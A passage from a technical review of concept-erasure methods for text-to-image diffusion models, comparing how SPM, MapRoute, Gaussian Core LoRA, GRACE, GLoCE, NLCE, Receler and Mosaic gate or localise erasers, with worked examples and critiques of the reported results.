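Latent Anchoring limits an eraser's side effects during training, but Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't enough once several erasers run together. They therefore add a gate called Facilitated Transport. For a target concept $c$ and a prompt $p$, the eraser's strength is

$$\gamma^c(p)=\max(s_f,\,s_t),\qquad s_t=\frac{|T(c)\cap T(p)|}{|T(c)|}$$

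Here $s_f$ is the cosine similarity between CLIP's text embeddings of the prompt and the concept. $T$ splits text into tokens, so $s_t$ is the share of the concept's tokens that also occur in the prompt. The program computes one strength per eraser and prompt, then multiplies the eraser's correction by it in every layer and at every denoising step.

The method also counts tokens because CLIP similarity can be low even when the prompt names the target. The table's first row is Lyu and colleagues' example. The similarities in the other two rows are invented for illustration, and the token shares assume that the tokenizer splits the painter's name into "van" and "gogh".

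| Prompt, with Van Gogh as the target | CLIP similarity | Share of tokens | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh | 0.46 | 1 | 1 |
| The swirling night sky above the village | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| A white van outside the village shop | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The middle prompt implies a Van Gogh without naming him, so the eraser runs at 40% strength. That may still be enough, because training with $\eta=1$ sets a target beyond the surrogate. In the earlier example, the full correction lowers the prediction from 0.24 to 0.16. If the correction shrinks in proportion to the strength, the prediction at 40% is 0.208, which guidance turns into 0.26, compared with 0.50 without an eraser. But this assumes the eraser reaches its target at full strength, and SPM's weak results on Snoopy suggest that some erasers don't.

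One remedy for implied targets is to double the eraser's strength, as Lyu and colleagues do for nudity and recommend for artists' styles. If the doubling multiplies the gate's output, a strength of 0.40 becomes 0.80. But it also doubles the unwanted corrections on unrelated prompts.

The word "van" in the last row opens the gate halfway because it is also part of the painter's name. Titles cause more trouble than names because they often contain common words. If the tokenizer splits *The Starry Night* into its three words, any prompt for "the harbour at night" contains two of them, and the eraser for the painting runs at 67% or more.

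Lyu and colleagues tested concepts with shared words. For example, an eraser for Batman largely preserved other names ending in "man". They conclude that distance in CLIP's space measures similarity better than token overlap does. That may hold for Latent Anchoring, which uses only the distance, but it doesn't justify the gate, whose formula takes the larger of the two numbers and so never gives a strength below the token overlap. The preserved images show that a partly open gate can be harmless when the regulator responds weakly to the prompt.

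The formula also has no threshold. The strength is zero only if the prompt shares no token with the target and the CLIP cosine similarity between the two texts is zero or negative, which is rare. An unrelated prompt therefore usually activates every eraser in the library weakly. Twenty erasers at a strength of 0.2 add up to as much as four at full strength. A cut-off at, say, 0.3 would leave many harmless prompts unaffected, but it would also switch the eraser off for prompts that only hint at the target.

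Computing the strengths takes little time, but each SPM still adds 0.15 seconds to an image, even at a strength of 0.05, unless the program skips weak erasers. Merging the erasers would avoid this delay but also remove the gate.

### What the gate contributed in the test on Mickey

Lyu and colleagues measured how much the gate and Latent Anchoring each contribute by erasing Mickey with and without them.

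| Safeguards | CLIP score, Mickey (lower is better) | CLIP error rate, Mickey, % (higher is better) | FID, Snoopy | FID, Pikachu | FID, dog | FID, legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.68 | 78.88 | 103.50 | 98.70 | 37.80 | 60.61 |
| Latent Anchoring | 53.67 | 35.12 | 50.33 | 42.69 | 16.52 | 27.29 |
| Gate | 54.06 | 41.12 | 42.25 | 35.61 | 17.69 | 28.34 |
| Both | 63.04 | 13.50 | 31.28 | 25.62 | 7.40 | 10.67 |

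Without either safeguard, SPM erases thoroughly but damages everything else, much as ESD did when it erased Snoopy. So it is the safeguards, not the small size of the one-dimensional adapter, that preserve other concepts, but they also remove most of the measured erasure. With them, the error rate on Mickey falls from 78.88% to 13.50%, compared with 2.50% for the unedited model.

The gate alone and Latent Anchoring alone give almost the same CLIP score on Mickey, so their side effects are easy to compare. The gate preserves similar characters better, but dogs and legislators slightly worse. The gate is therefore about as useful here as the anchoring loss, even though it needs no training. Using both preserves more than using either alone.

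The scores for Mickey himself remain puzzling. The gate should be fully open for every test prompt, since all of them name him, yet switching it on raises his CLIP score by 8 points without anchoring and by 9 points with anchoring. Lyu and colleagues note the lower erasure scores and argue from their sample images that Mickey was already gone and the remaining differences came from things like the background. That makes the scores less worrying, but it doesn't explain how a fully open gate could affect the background.

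The pattern would make sense if the gated runs used a strength below 1 for prompts with Mickey's name, for example because the program used only the CLIP similarity, or if the ungated runs used a strength above 1. In either case, some of the gate's apparent benefit to Snoopy and Pikachu would come from a weaker eraser rather than from the gate's ability to tell prompts apart. Printing the strength that the program computes for "a photo of Mickey" would settle this, and anyone reusing SPM should check it.

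Taken at face value, this test is evidence against the third claim, because the gate cuts the error rate by about half without anchoring and by more than half with anchoring.

### When the gate opens for nothing

Lyu and colleagues show a failure case in which the prompt contains "Mickey" but the original model doesn't draw him. The picture needs no erasing, yet the SPM changes it because the name activates it. Any rule based only on the prompt can fail this way, since it has no information about what the model will draw.

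Minnie is a different problem because her name probably shares no token with Mickey's, so CLIP similarity must be opening the gate for her. A threshold would help only if descriptions of Mickey that leave out his name scored higher than "Minnie" does. Since she is a cartoon mouse from the same films, some of those descriptions probably score lower.

### MapRoute: choosing small networks by rank

Li, Liang and colleagues presented MapRoute at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. It leaves the image-generating network unchanged and edits the text embedding before the network receives it. Each target has its own small network, called a mapper, placed after the text encoder. The mapper should turn the target's embedding into a surrogate's and return every other embedding unchanged.

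Training has two stages. In the first, the mapper learns to copy its input for a dictionary of 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases common in image captions. In the second, it learns to replace the target while still copying the dictionary and 8,578 names of people. Li, Liang and colleagues describe the mapping as linear, but each of the mapper's three layers includes a nonlinear function. The method needs this nonlinearity because a linear map that leaves 768 linearly independent embeddings unchanged must leave every 768-dimensional embedding unchanged, including the target's.

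Because the mapper handles the target as a special case, almost any concept can serve as the surrogate. One eraser turns "truck" into "cat", and others replace Cameron Diaz with Bruce Lee or with a truck. The training losses involve only text embeddings, so training never runs the image network and takes 13.3 minutes per target on an A100 GPU.

For each prompt, the router compares the prompt's embedding with the embeddings of all the targets, picks the $K$ most similar targets and runs their mappers one after another. Because it selects targets by rank alone, it always runs $K$ mappers, however low the similarities are. If $K=2$ and a prompt names Mickey, Donald Duck and Goofy, at least one of them will not get his mapper. For "a lion on a beach", two mappers still run, although neither has anything to remove. The paper's main text gives no value for $K$ and no minimum similarity.

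Preservation therefore depends heavily on how well the selected mappers copy what they should leave alone. In the paper's component tests, accuracy on the object classes to keep fell from 99.53% to 19.49% without the loss that makes a mapper copy the dictionary, and to 16.33% with two layers instead of three. When the library holds a single mapper, the router always picks it, so tests with one target don't measure routing.

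The test on 50 celebrities is more informative. A face classifier recognised non-target celebrities in 90.16% of their images, compared with 91.22% for the unedited model. The router presumably helped by keeping most of the mappers out of each image. But Li, Liang and colleagues' main results don't include a run without the router, so much of the result could be due to the mappers' own selectivity.

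Order also matters when mappers run in series. Suppose one mapper turns trucks into cats and another turns cats into ships. A prompt for a truck produces a ship if the truck mapper runs first, but if the cat mapper runs first it produces a cat, which is a forbidden concept. A library can avoid this by never using one target as the surrogate for another, but developers who train mappers independently would have to agree on that rule.

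### Gaussian Core LoRA: fitting a region around the target

A name can identify Mickey, but a broad concept such as violence covers fistfights, battlefields and wounds, so *Gaussian Core LoRA* (September 2026) locates it with examples instead of a word. To train an eraser for violence, the method combines subjects, descriptions and templates into 1,000 prompts, such as "A realistic image of two people in a violent confrontation". It averages each prompt's token embeddings, reduces the average to fewer dimensions and fits several Gaussian clusters to the results. For violence, a statistical criterion selects five clusters.

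The gate depends on how close a new prompt lies to these clusters. If $z$ is the prompt's reduced embedding, its squared distance from cluster $k$, scaled by the cluster's spread in each direction, is

$$d_k(z)=(z-\mu_k)^T\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the cluster's centre and $\Sigma_k$ holds its variances. Each cluster has a limit $\tau_k$, chosen so that about 95% of its training prompts fall within it. The strength is then

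$$g(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-r)/0.2}},\qquad r=\min_k\frac{d_k(z)}{\tau_k}$$

The strength is 0.5 at the edge of a cluster, where $r=1$. It rises to 0.92 at $r=0.5$ and falls to 0.08 at $r=1.5$ and 0.007 at $r=2$. Unlike SPM's formula, this one switches the eraser off almost completely for prompts clearly outside the target region. Prompts inside the region still get less than full strength. If the reduced embedding had 20 dimensions and the clusters fitted perfectly, the median target prompt would get about 0.87. Training can make up for this because the gate is part of the adapter's formula.

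The prompt also changes what the eraser does. An ordinary LoRA adds $BA$ to a weight matrix, while this one adds $g(z)\,B\,C(z)\,A$. The small matrix $C(z)$ depends on which clusters the prompt is near. Suppose $A$ produces two readings, $(1,0)$, and

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.3\\-0.4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The readings become $(1,-0.4)$, so $B$ adds its first correction at full size and subtracts 40% of its second. For a prompt near another cluster, $C$ would combine the same two corrections differently. The method limits how much $C$ can differ from the identity matrix, and this example is at the limit.

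For the adapter's training data, a language model rewrites each target prompt without the forbidden content. One loss pushes the adapted model's output on the original prompt towards the frozen model's output on the rewritten one. A second loss keeps the adapted model's output on the rewritten prompt unchanged.

The tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 cover seven kinds of unsafe content, each with its own adapter. On average, a classifier flagged 4.6% of images from unsafe prompts, compared with 5.0% for the best earlier method and 6.1% for MACE. On everyday captions, the CLIP score was 27.4, against 28.6 for the unedited model and 26.1 for the best competitor. FID was 22.6, against 26.5 for the next-best method. The FID figures are less reliable because each setting produced only 400 images, too few for a stable score. The comparison does not include SPM.

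The developers also ran attacks that search for prompts to bring the target back, optimising them separately against each edited model. The eraser let through 2.0%, 14.5% and 10.0% of images under three such attacks. Its rate was the lowest on two and narrowly the second lowest on the other.

No experiment removes the gate alone, but one varies the size of the target region for violence.

| Share of training prompts inside the limit | Violent images, % | FID, everyday captions | CLIP score, everyday captions |
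|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.8 | 21.7 | 27.9 |
| 95% | 5.5 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| 97.5% | 5.3 | 23.3 | 26.6 |
| 100% | 5.5 | 24.1 | 25.3 |

Widening the region beyond 95% barely improves erasure and makes everyday images match their captions less well. Some of those captions must lie close enough to the clusters for a slightly larger region to include them and open the gate. So even a fitted gate doesn't separate violent prompts cleanly from ordinary ones.

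Gaussian Core LoRA can erase 50 celebrities with one adapter, but it loses some of the benefit of separate erasers because adding another celebrity requires refitting the clusters and retraining the adapter. Its seven adapters for unsafe content could in principle run together, each with its own gate, but the reported scores come from seven separately edited models.

### GRACE: measuring the picture as it forms

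*GRACE* (September 2026) bases its gate on the U-Net's internal features. Before training an eraser, it runs 500 prompts containing the target through the frozen model and records the features in selected layers. It then finds the directions that account for 99% of the variation in each layer, giving more weight to prompts that CLIP rates as closer to the target. For the singer Ariana Grande, this took 6 to 12 directions per layer, out of 640 or 1,280.

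While the model generates an image, the program averages each layer's features over all positions in the image. It then measures what fraction of the averaged vector's length lies along the stored directions. *GRACE* calls this fraction the energy, $E$. With $K$ directions in a layer of $C$ channels, the strength is

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{1+e^{-40(E-\tau)}},\qquad \tau=\sqrt{\frac KC}+0.03$$

The square root is the energy that a random feature vector would typically have. With 8 directions out of 1,280, it is 0.079, so the threshold is 0.109. An energy of 0.2 gives a strength of 0.97. At the random level the strength is still 0.23, whatever the size of the layer, because the threshold is only 0.03 higher and the curve isn't steep enough to fall close to zero over that margin. Real features also aren't random. The stored directions capture how images of the target vary, and some of that variation,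 such as lighting or background, is likely to occur in other pictures too. The paper acknowledges that its formula doesn't guarantee a low energy for harmless images.

A second factor, which depends on the denoising step, keeps the eraser nearly off at the start and then turns it on over about six of the 50 steps, at a point chosen for each concept. Turning it on earlier erases the concept more thoroughly but changes neighbouring concepts and overall image quality more.

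GRACE's adapters are small two-layer networks trained towards a target computed from the prompt. Suppose CLIP embeds "Snoopy" as $(1,0)$ and "Snoopy on a beach" as $(0.8,0.6)$. Subtracting the part along Snoopy leaves $(0,0.6)$, which becomes $(0,1)$ after scaling to length one. Training pushes CLIP's embedding of the generated image towards that vector. A second loss penalises changes to the features outside the stored directions. Unlike Latent Anchoring, GRACE doesn't compare outputs on harmless prompts with the frozen model's during training, so it relies more on the gate to preserve those outputs.

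In the paper's nudity test, removing the gate lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions from 25.38 to 22.15 and raised the FID from 19.27 to 27.50. The unedited model's CLIP score is 26.73, so the gate prevented about 70% of the drop. A detector found no nudity with or without the gate. The gated eraser therefore removed as much as the ungated one in this test and did less damage, as the third claim requires. But because both versions scored zero, the test can't show whether the gate slightly weakens erasure.

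*GRACE* also compares its method with SPM and SPEED on cartoon characters. The next table gives results after erasing Snoopy alone, Snoopy and Winnie the Pooh, and those two plus Hello Kitty. All three methods ran on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| | CLIP score, Snoopy (lower is better) | FID, Pikachu (lower is better) | CLIP score, everyday captions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED | 20.90 / 19.53 / 19.34 | 21.43 / 23.88 / 29.67 | 26.31 / 25.11 / 24.53 |
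| SPM | 19.38 / 18.57 / 18.25 | 32.37 / 40.77 / 44.32 | 26.19 / 24.47 / 24.07 |
| GRACE | 20.07 / 19.23 / 19.02 | 19.74 / 21.53 / 23.68 | 26.65 / 26.15 / 26.06 |

SPM removes Snoopy slightly more thoroughly by this measure, but GRACE changes Pikachu about half as much as SPM does when three erasers run. GRACE's advantage is smaller for dogs, bears and cats, the broader categories to which the three characters belong, where its FID is only 0.6 to 3.7 points lower than SPM's. GRACE also differs from SPM in its training, its adapters and its rule for combining them, so its advantage can't be attributed to the gate alone.

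The paper's comparison on artists' styles is weak evidence. Its FID values for Van Gogh's style after erasure, 195.76 for ESD and 198.65 for SPM, are exactly those that Lyu and colleagues published for a different base model. Two of its values for SPEED match those they published for another method, Safe Latent Diffusion. New measurements would be very unlikely to agree to two decimal places.

GRACE's gate protects unrelated prompts less well as the list of erased concepts grows. The CLIP score on everyday captions was 25.78 with 10 celebrities erased, 24.11 with 20 and 22.86 with 50. Few everyday captions call for a celebrity, so perfect gates would have kept the score near the unedited model's 26.73. Fifty gates at the random-level strength of 0.23 would add up to more than eleven full-strength erasers, and GRACE's correction for overlapping erasers could reduce that by at most half. With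 50 celebrities erased, GRACE still kept other celebrities' faces recognisable in 83.02% of images, compared with 81.16% for SPEED and 78.57% for MACE.

Attacks show that measuring features doesn't guarantee detection. Under Ring-A-Bell, which searches for prompts, GRACE produced no nudity and SPM produced it in 14.5% of images. Another attack searches for text embeddings directly. Such an embedding needn't correspond to any words, so counting tokens doesn't protect against it. GRACE should resist this attack better because its gate doesn't depend on the wording, but it still produced nudity in 41.5% of images, compared with 47.0% for SPM. The results don't show whether the gate stayed too low or the adapter failed at full strength.

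### What each method reads, misses and costs

The four methods differ in the information they use and in the work they need before and during generation.

| | Basis for the choice | Preparation for a new target, besides training | Work for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | Words of the prompt and its CLIP embedding | None | One comparison per eraser, then every eraser's corrections at every step |
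| MapRoute | Rank of each target by similarity to the prompt | None | One comparison per target, then $K$ small networks, once |
| Gaussian Core LoRA | Distance from clusters of example prompts | 1,000 prompts and fitted clusters | One distance per cluster, then the adapter at every step |
| GRACE | U-Net features | 500 prompts run through the model | A measurement in each adapted layer at every step, plus the adapters |

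SPM's simple rule suits a shared library because a new eraser needs only a name. SPMs are also the easiest to store, at 1.7 megabytes each, compared with 29.7 megabytes for GRACE's recommended adapters. GRACE's stored directions are also specific to one model, so GRACE estimates them again for each new model.

*GRACE* gives a total time for erasing 20 concepts on five models of 15.85 hours with its own method and 35.25 hours with SPM, but the SPM total includes retraining for every model. If each SPM were trained once and reused, as Lyu and colleagues intend, the total would be 11.25 hours based on the same figures. That saving depends on how well the erasers transfer between models.

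Long prompts are hard for methods that summarise the whole text. Gaussian Core LoRA averages the token embeddings, so one violent phrase among fifty harmless words may not move the average into the target region. CLIP similarity can fall for the same reason, as it did in the Van Gogh example. SPM's token count doesn't depend on length, but it works only if the prompt names the concept.

For a description such as "a cheerful cartoon mouse with round black ears and red shorts", SPM has to rely on CLIP similarity. MapRoute may choose the eraser better, because Mickey Mouse could be the closest target even if the similarity is modest. But the mapper must also recognise the description, or it will copy the description unchanged. Gaussian Core LoRA would detect the description if the training prompts included similar ones.

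Only GRACE could in principle handle both this description and the prompt that names Mickey without producing him, because its gate responds to the image as it forms. *GRACE* doesn't test either case. The method measures energy by averaging features over the whole image, so a small Mickey in the corner of a crowded street contributes little and may not open the gate. If the gate does open, the eraser acts on the entire street.

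## Confining an eraser to part of the image

A gate that sets one strength for the whole image cannot handle a prompt such as "Mickey Mouse and Pikachu playing with a golden retriever" when both characters must be removed and the dog kept. The prompt names both targets, so SPM's gate opens fully for both erasers, and each applies its correction at every position in the image, including where the dog is. The regulators may respond less to the dog than to Mickey, but they are never trained on a scene that contains both a target and something to keep.

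Local erasure removes a target from the region it occupies and leaves the rest of the image intact. Lee, Lim and Chun (2025) made this a separate aim in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* because earlier work had mostly tested preservation on prompts without the target.

### GLoCE: a gate at every position

Their method, GLoCE, attaches small modules to the outputs of layers in the network. Each module treats every position in the image separately. If $X$ is the feature vector at one position, the module replaces it with

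$$f(X)=(1-s)\,X+s\,[\mu_{sur}+P\,(X-\mu_{tar})]$$

Here $\mu_{tar}$ and $\mu_{sur}$ are the average features in images of the target and the surrogate, and $s$ is a gate between 0 and 1. The matrix $P$ takes the deviation from the target's average, removes the main directions in which images of the target vary, and keeps only what lies along the main directions of the surrogate. For celebrities, the surrogate is a blend of three people who are unlike the target. With this blend, the target was recognisable in 1.17% of images, compared with 9.67% when the surrogate was "a person".

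The gate takes a reading at the same position:

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\alpha\left[(v^T(X-\mu_{gen}))^2-\gamma\right]\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\mu_{gen}$ is the average feature for a generic prompt such as "a celebrity", and $v$ is the direction in which the target differs most from that average. To set the threshold $\gamma$, Lee and colleagues take the highest readings in images of three similar celebrities and add a margin. They make $\alpha$ so large that the gate is almost always fully on or off. For celebrities, a reading 0.0025 above the threshold gives a strength of 0.99.

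Suppose $v=(1,0)$, $\mu_{gen}=(1,1)$ and $\gamma=5$. A position on the target's face with features $(4,2)$ has a reading of 9, which is above $\gamma$, so the gate opens. A position on another face with features $(2.5,3)$ has a reading of 2.25, so the module does not change it. If $\mu_{tar}=(4,1)$, $\mu_{sur}=(1,3)$ and $P$ keeps only the second coordinate, the first position's features become $(1,3)+(0,1)=(1,4)$.

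GLoCE computes all these values from a few generated images, without gradient training. According to Lee and colleagues, erasing a celebrity takes about two minutes on an A6000 GPU and adds 100,000 parameters, about a quarter as many as an SPM. When several modules are loaded, only the one whose gate is most open acts at each position. This prevents the overshoot that summing their corrections would produce within a layer.

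### Erasing one of two people

The main test uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and prompts that name two celebrities, one to erase and one to keep. It includes only prompts for which a face classifier confidently recognised both people in the unedited image. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues later used this benchmark to test SPM and their own method, NLCE, in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026). The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier recognised the erased person, followed by the percentage for the kept person.

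| Erased person | Anna Kendrick | Elon Musk | Bill Clinton |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.00 / 43.33 | 58.00 / 72.67 | 5.33 / 58.00 |
| MACE | 10.00 / 78.00 | 0.00 / 70.67 | 8.00 / 65.33 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.00 / 93.33 | 3.33 / 92.00 | 2.67 / 94.67 |
| GLoCE | 1.33 / 94.67 | 0.67 / 95.33 | 0.00 / 95.33 |
| NLCE | 0.00 / 94.00 | 0.00 / 93.33 | 1.33 / 96.67 |

SPM loses the person it should keep in 27% to 57% of images. Its erasers may have had too little training. Shi and colleagues report removing ten concepts with SPM in under two hours, but at the 1.2 hours per concept that Lyu and colleagues report, it would take twelve. Safe Latent Diffusion steers the noise prediction away from the target during generation and adds no adapter. It does almost as well as GLoCE, so a learned spatial gate is not the only way to pass this test.

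GLoCE's results barely change when it holds modules for 50 celebrities. The classifier recognised the erased person in 1.17% of images and the kept person in 95.17%, compared with averages of 1.0% and 95.5% when one person was erased. With 50 celebrities, MACE's figures were 9.50% and 81.83%. GLoCE's results are good evidence that erasing many people does little harm, but every prompt contained only one target, so the test doesn't show what happens when two modules act in the same image.

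GLoCE's gate accounts for much of the preservation. Removing it lowered recognition of the kept person from 95.17% to 74.83%, while recognition of the erased person fell only from 1.17% to 0.67%. SPM's gate appeared to weaken its Mickey eraser, lowering the error rate by about half or more, so GLoCE's test supports the claim about gating much better than SPM's does.

GLoCE's lead is smaller for objects. When erasing "dog" from scenes that also contained another object, GLoCE left the dog in 5.08% of images and kept the other object in 92.37%, compared with 7.63% and 83.90% for MACE. On Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer, GLoCE erased Barack Obama and Queen Elizabeth less thoroughly, leaving them recognisable in about 9% of images, and kept the other person in only about 75%.

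### Neighbouring concepts

Shi and colleagues argue that GLoCE also weakens concepts closely related to the target. To show this, they erased one flower species or dog breed at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used classifiers to check images of the target and of the other species or breeds. The table gives the percentage of target images still recognised as the target, then the percentage of the other images recognised correctly.

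| Erased concept | Alpine sea holly | Camellia | Chesapeake Bay retriever | Bluetick (a hound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 4 / 69.0 | 28 / 69.1 | 8 / 60.4 | 12 / 60.8 |
| GLoCE | 32 / 78.9 | 92 / 78.6 | 84 / 74.5 | 28 / 73.6 |
| NLCE | 0 / 82.1 | 12 / 84.2 | 16 / 79.1 | 0 / 75.9 |

GLoCE loses 21 to 26 points on the neighbours and NLCE loses 16 to 24, so they differ by only two to six points. The unedited model scores 100% throughout, so any edit can only lower the score. Its score may be this high because the test includes only classes that it draws reliably.

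GLoCE's failure to erase is a bigger problem. Camellias still appear in 92% of images and Chesapeake Bay retrievers in 84%, although each figure is based on only 25 images. A likely cause is the gate's threshold, which depends on the concepts most similar to the target. If a gardenia gives nearly as high a reading as a camellia, the gate will stay shut for both.

NLCE deals with neighbours explicitly. For each target, it searches Wikipedia titles for similar concepts, discards abstract or obscure ones and ranks the rest by CLIP similarity. For the bluetick, this finds the beagle and the basset hound, but also the cartoon character Huckleberry Hound. NLCE then edits the text keys and values in cross-attention with

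$$P=I-\beta P_{tar}+\gamma P_{near}P_{tar}$$

The second term removes the target's directions, and the third restores whatever part of them the neighbours share. Let the target be $(1,0)$, a neighbour $(0.6,0.8)$ and both settings 1. Without the third term, the neighbour becomes $(0,0.8)$, whose cosine similarity with the original is 0.8. Adding the third term changes the result to $(0.216,1.088)$ and raises the similarity to 0.90. The target becomes $(0.36,0.48)$, which points in the same direction as the original neighbour. This fits the reported images, in which erased sea hollies look like asters or daisies.

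NLCE's edit to the keys and values applies to the whole image. NLCE confines the rest of the erasure by running the U-Net twice at each step. The first pass finds where the image attends to the target's words. The second weakens that attention and sets the features to zero where it was strong.

With ten dog breeds erased, NLCE left the targets in 26.8% of images and kept 91.9% of the others, compared with 78.0% and 78.3% for GLoCE and 43.2% and 58.1% for SPM. NLCE's preservation score is puzzling because it stays at exactly 91.90% for three values of $\gamma$, the setting that controls how much of the neighbours is restored. If the edit was active on those prompts, changing $\gamma$ should have changed the score, and if it was inactive, the score should have matched the unedited model's 100%.

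### Receler: learning where to act

Receler confines its eraser during training and uses no mask when generating images. As the frozen model processes the target prompt, the program averages the attention maps for the target's words and marks the positions above a threshold. Huang and colleagues then penalise whatever the eraser adds outside this mask $M$:

$$L_{reg}=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|o_l\odot(1-M)\|^2$$

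where $o_l$ is the eraser's output in layer $l$ of $L$, $M$ is resized to match it, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The eraser has to learn to recognise the target's region by itself, since it won't have the mask later.

Adding this penalty to the basic eraser raised detection of kept classes from 77.4% to 79.8%. It also reduced detection of the target under paraphrased prompts from 34.9% to 26.3%, so confinement doesn't have to weaken erasure. However, the target and the kept classes appeared in separate prompts, so these figures don't measure erasure within part of an image.

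To remove several concepts, Huang and colleagues average the outputs of separately trained erasers, and they show the results only as sample images. Averaging seems a poor fit for erasers that stay within their own regions. If Mickey's eraser adds nothing where Pikachu is, averaging it with Pikachu's eraser halves the correction there, whereas adding the two would leave it at full strength.

### Mosaic: choosing a prediction for each region

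*Mosaic* keeps the erasers separate throughout and selects which one to use at each position. It works on FLUX.1-dev, whose architecture needs its own erasers, and trains one rank-8 LoRA per concept for 200 steps. The adapters change the layers that produce queries and keys for the text tokens. The erasing loss is ESD's, with velocities replacing noise predictions, plus a penalty on attention to the target's words. Other loss terms preserve ordinary generation and make synonyms less likely to bring the target back.

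During generation, the program runs the original model and each erased version on the same noisy image. For eraser $i$, it measures how far the two predictions differ at each position:

$$D_i=\|v_{base}-v_i\|$$

The method relies on this difference being largest where the target is about to appear. The developers compared the difference maps with outlines from SAM 3, a segmentation model, and found high overlap in the early and middle steps. They also show failures in which the overlap varies widely for the same concept.

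The program rescales each difference map to the range 0 to 1, giving $M_i$, and multiplies it by the eraser's share of the total difference, $r_i=D_i/\sum_jD_j$. It applies an eraser wherever $r_iM_i$ is at least 0.07. The following example uses invented differences for a scene with Mario and a polar bear.

| Position | $D$, Mario's eraser | $D$, bear's eraser | $rM$, Mario's eraser | $rM$, bear's eraser | Prediction used |
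|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.05 | Mario's eraser |
| Polar bear | 2 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Bear's eraser |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Original model |

The rescaled maps alone would give the wrong eraser 0.25 in each of the first two rows, well above the threshold. Multiplying by the share prevents both erasers from acting on the same place.

The formula for the final blend contains an error. With $\widetilde M_i$ equal to 1 where eraser $i$ takes over and 0 elsewhere, it reads

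$$v=\sum_i\widetilde M_iv_i+\widetilde M_{base}v_{base},\qquad \widetilde M_{base}=1-\prod_i\widetilde M_i$$

The text describes $\widetilde M_{base}$ as active only where no eraser is active. At Mario's position, however, the product is $1\times0=0$, so the base mask is 1 and the program would add the original prediction to the erased one. With an original velocity of 0.5 and an erased velocity of 0.2, the result would be 0.7. The mask $\prod_i(1-\widetilde M_i)$ fits the description and gives 0.2. The two formulas agree only when there is a single target.

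Even with the corrected mask, two erasers could pass the threshold in the same place, for example if Mario hugged the bear, and the sum would then contain two full predictions. The published code presumably handles both cases differently, since doubled velocities would probably ruin the pictures. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the code.

Rescaling also makes every difference map reach 1 somewhere, however small the differences are, so an eraser usually takes over part of the picture even when its target is absent. Mosaic therefore still needs a router to choose the erasers for each prompt.

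Running the erasers separately is expensive. A step with $k$ targets needs $k+1$ runs of the model. The developers limit blending to the early steps, which the text gives as the first 21, though the reported costs fit 22 of the 28 steps, numbered 0 to 21. If each remaining step takes one run, the total cost relative to ordinary generation is

$$\frac{22(k+1)+6}{28}\approx1+0.79k$$

This gives 2.57 for two targets, close to the reported 2.55, and 3.36 for three. Each extra target thus adds 79% overhead relative to the original, whereas an SPM adds about 5%.

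### CoME-Bench: several targets in one scene

To test such scenes, *Mosaic* introduces CoME-Bench, a set of about 28,000 prompts that each contain two or three targets from a list of ten characters and ten objects. A language model wrote the scenes, FLUX drew each one three times, and a vision-language model checked that every target appeared in all three images.

After erasure, another vision-language model compares each image with reference pictures of the target to check whether the target is still there. Its instructions are to count the target as absent in doubtful cases, which favours the erasers. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column estimates how often all targets would disappear if Mosaic's erasers worked as well together as they do alone and failed independently.

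| Targets in the scene | EraseAnything | MACE | Mosaic | Estimate from single erasers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two characters | 4.0 | 29.2 | 55.2 | 82 |
| One character, one object | 2.9 | 20.9 | 34.2 | 53 |
| Two objects | 1.3 | 13.5 | 23.7 | 33 |
| Three characters | 2.6 | 22.9 | 24.8 | 74 |
| Two characters, one object | 1.0 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 48 |
| One character, two objects | 0.5 | 15.2 | 13.7 | 30 |
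| Three objects | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 19 |

Mosaic has a clear lead with two targets but is roughly level with MACE with three. This is partly because some of its erasers are weak. Used alone, they succeeded in 91% of images for characters but only 58% for objects, ranging from 16% for the wolf to 100% for Luigi. Combining them lowers success further, especially with three characters, where the rate is a third of the estimate based on their individual results. The shortfall is even larger if the benchmark scores each target separately, because the estimate for characters would then be 91%.

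Separately trained erasers can therefore be used in the same scene without joint training or orthogonality losses, but the first claim requires them to work as well together as alone, and they don't. Giving each eraser its own region keeps their corrections from adding up in one place, but they can still interfere with each other. A mask may miss part of a character, and each erased region becomes part of the noisy image that every eraser receives at the next step.

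Stopping the blending early explains little of the loss. In the ablations, stopping after step 21 lowered success only from 43.1% to 40.9%, though stopping after step 16 lowered it to 35.5%. The form of the mask mattered more. Masks that switch fully on or off reached 43.1%, compared with 34.5% for gradual ones, which let some of the original prediction through. Without the multiplication by each eraser's share, on-off masks reached 39.1% and gradual ones 26.3%.

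The baselines are weak. If the developers averaged the thin matrices $A$ and $B$ of EraseAnything's adapters separately, as their formula suggests, each of two erasers ran at a quarter of its strength, mixed with unwanted cross terms. This averaging could explain the near-zero scores. For MACE, they applied only its fusion step to the adapters. They did not test a plain sum at full strength, so the benchmark does not measure how much Mosaic's masks improve on SPM's way of combining erasers.

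Mosaic's advantage over MACE is clearer in what it preserves. In scenes with two characters, 92.5% of the other things named in the prompt were still visible with Mosaic, compared with 81.2% with MACE. With three objects, the figures were 88.7% and 73.2%, a gap that outweighs MACE's tiny lead in erasure there. However, all three methods changed the two-character images considerably, including EraseAnything, which removed almost nothing. They scored between 0.37 and 0.38 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1.

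Sample images suggest that Mosaic also works on celebrities, but the developers don't expect it to work well on artists' styles. A style covers the whole image, so the difference between the two predictions doesn't single out a region to replace.

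## Using an eraser on another model

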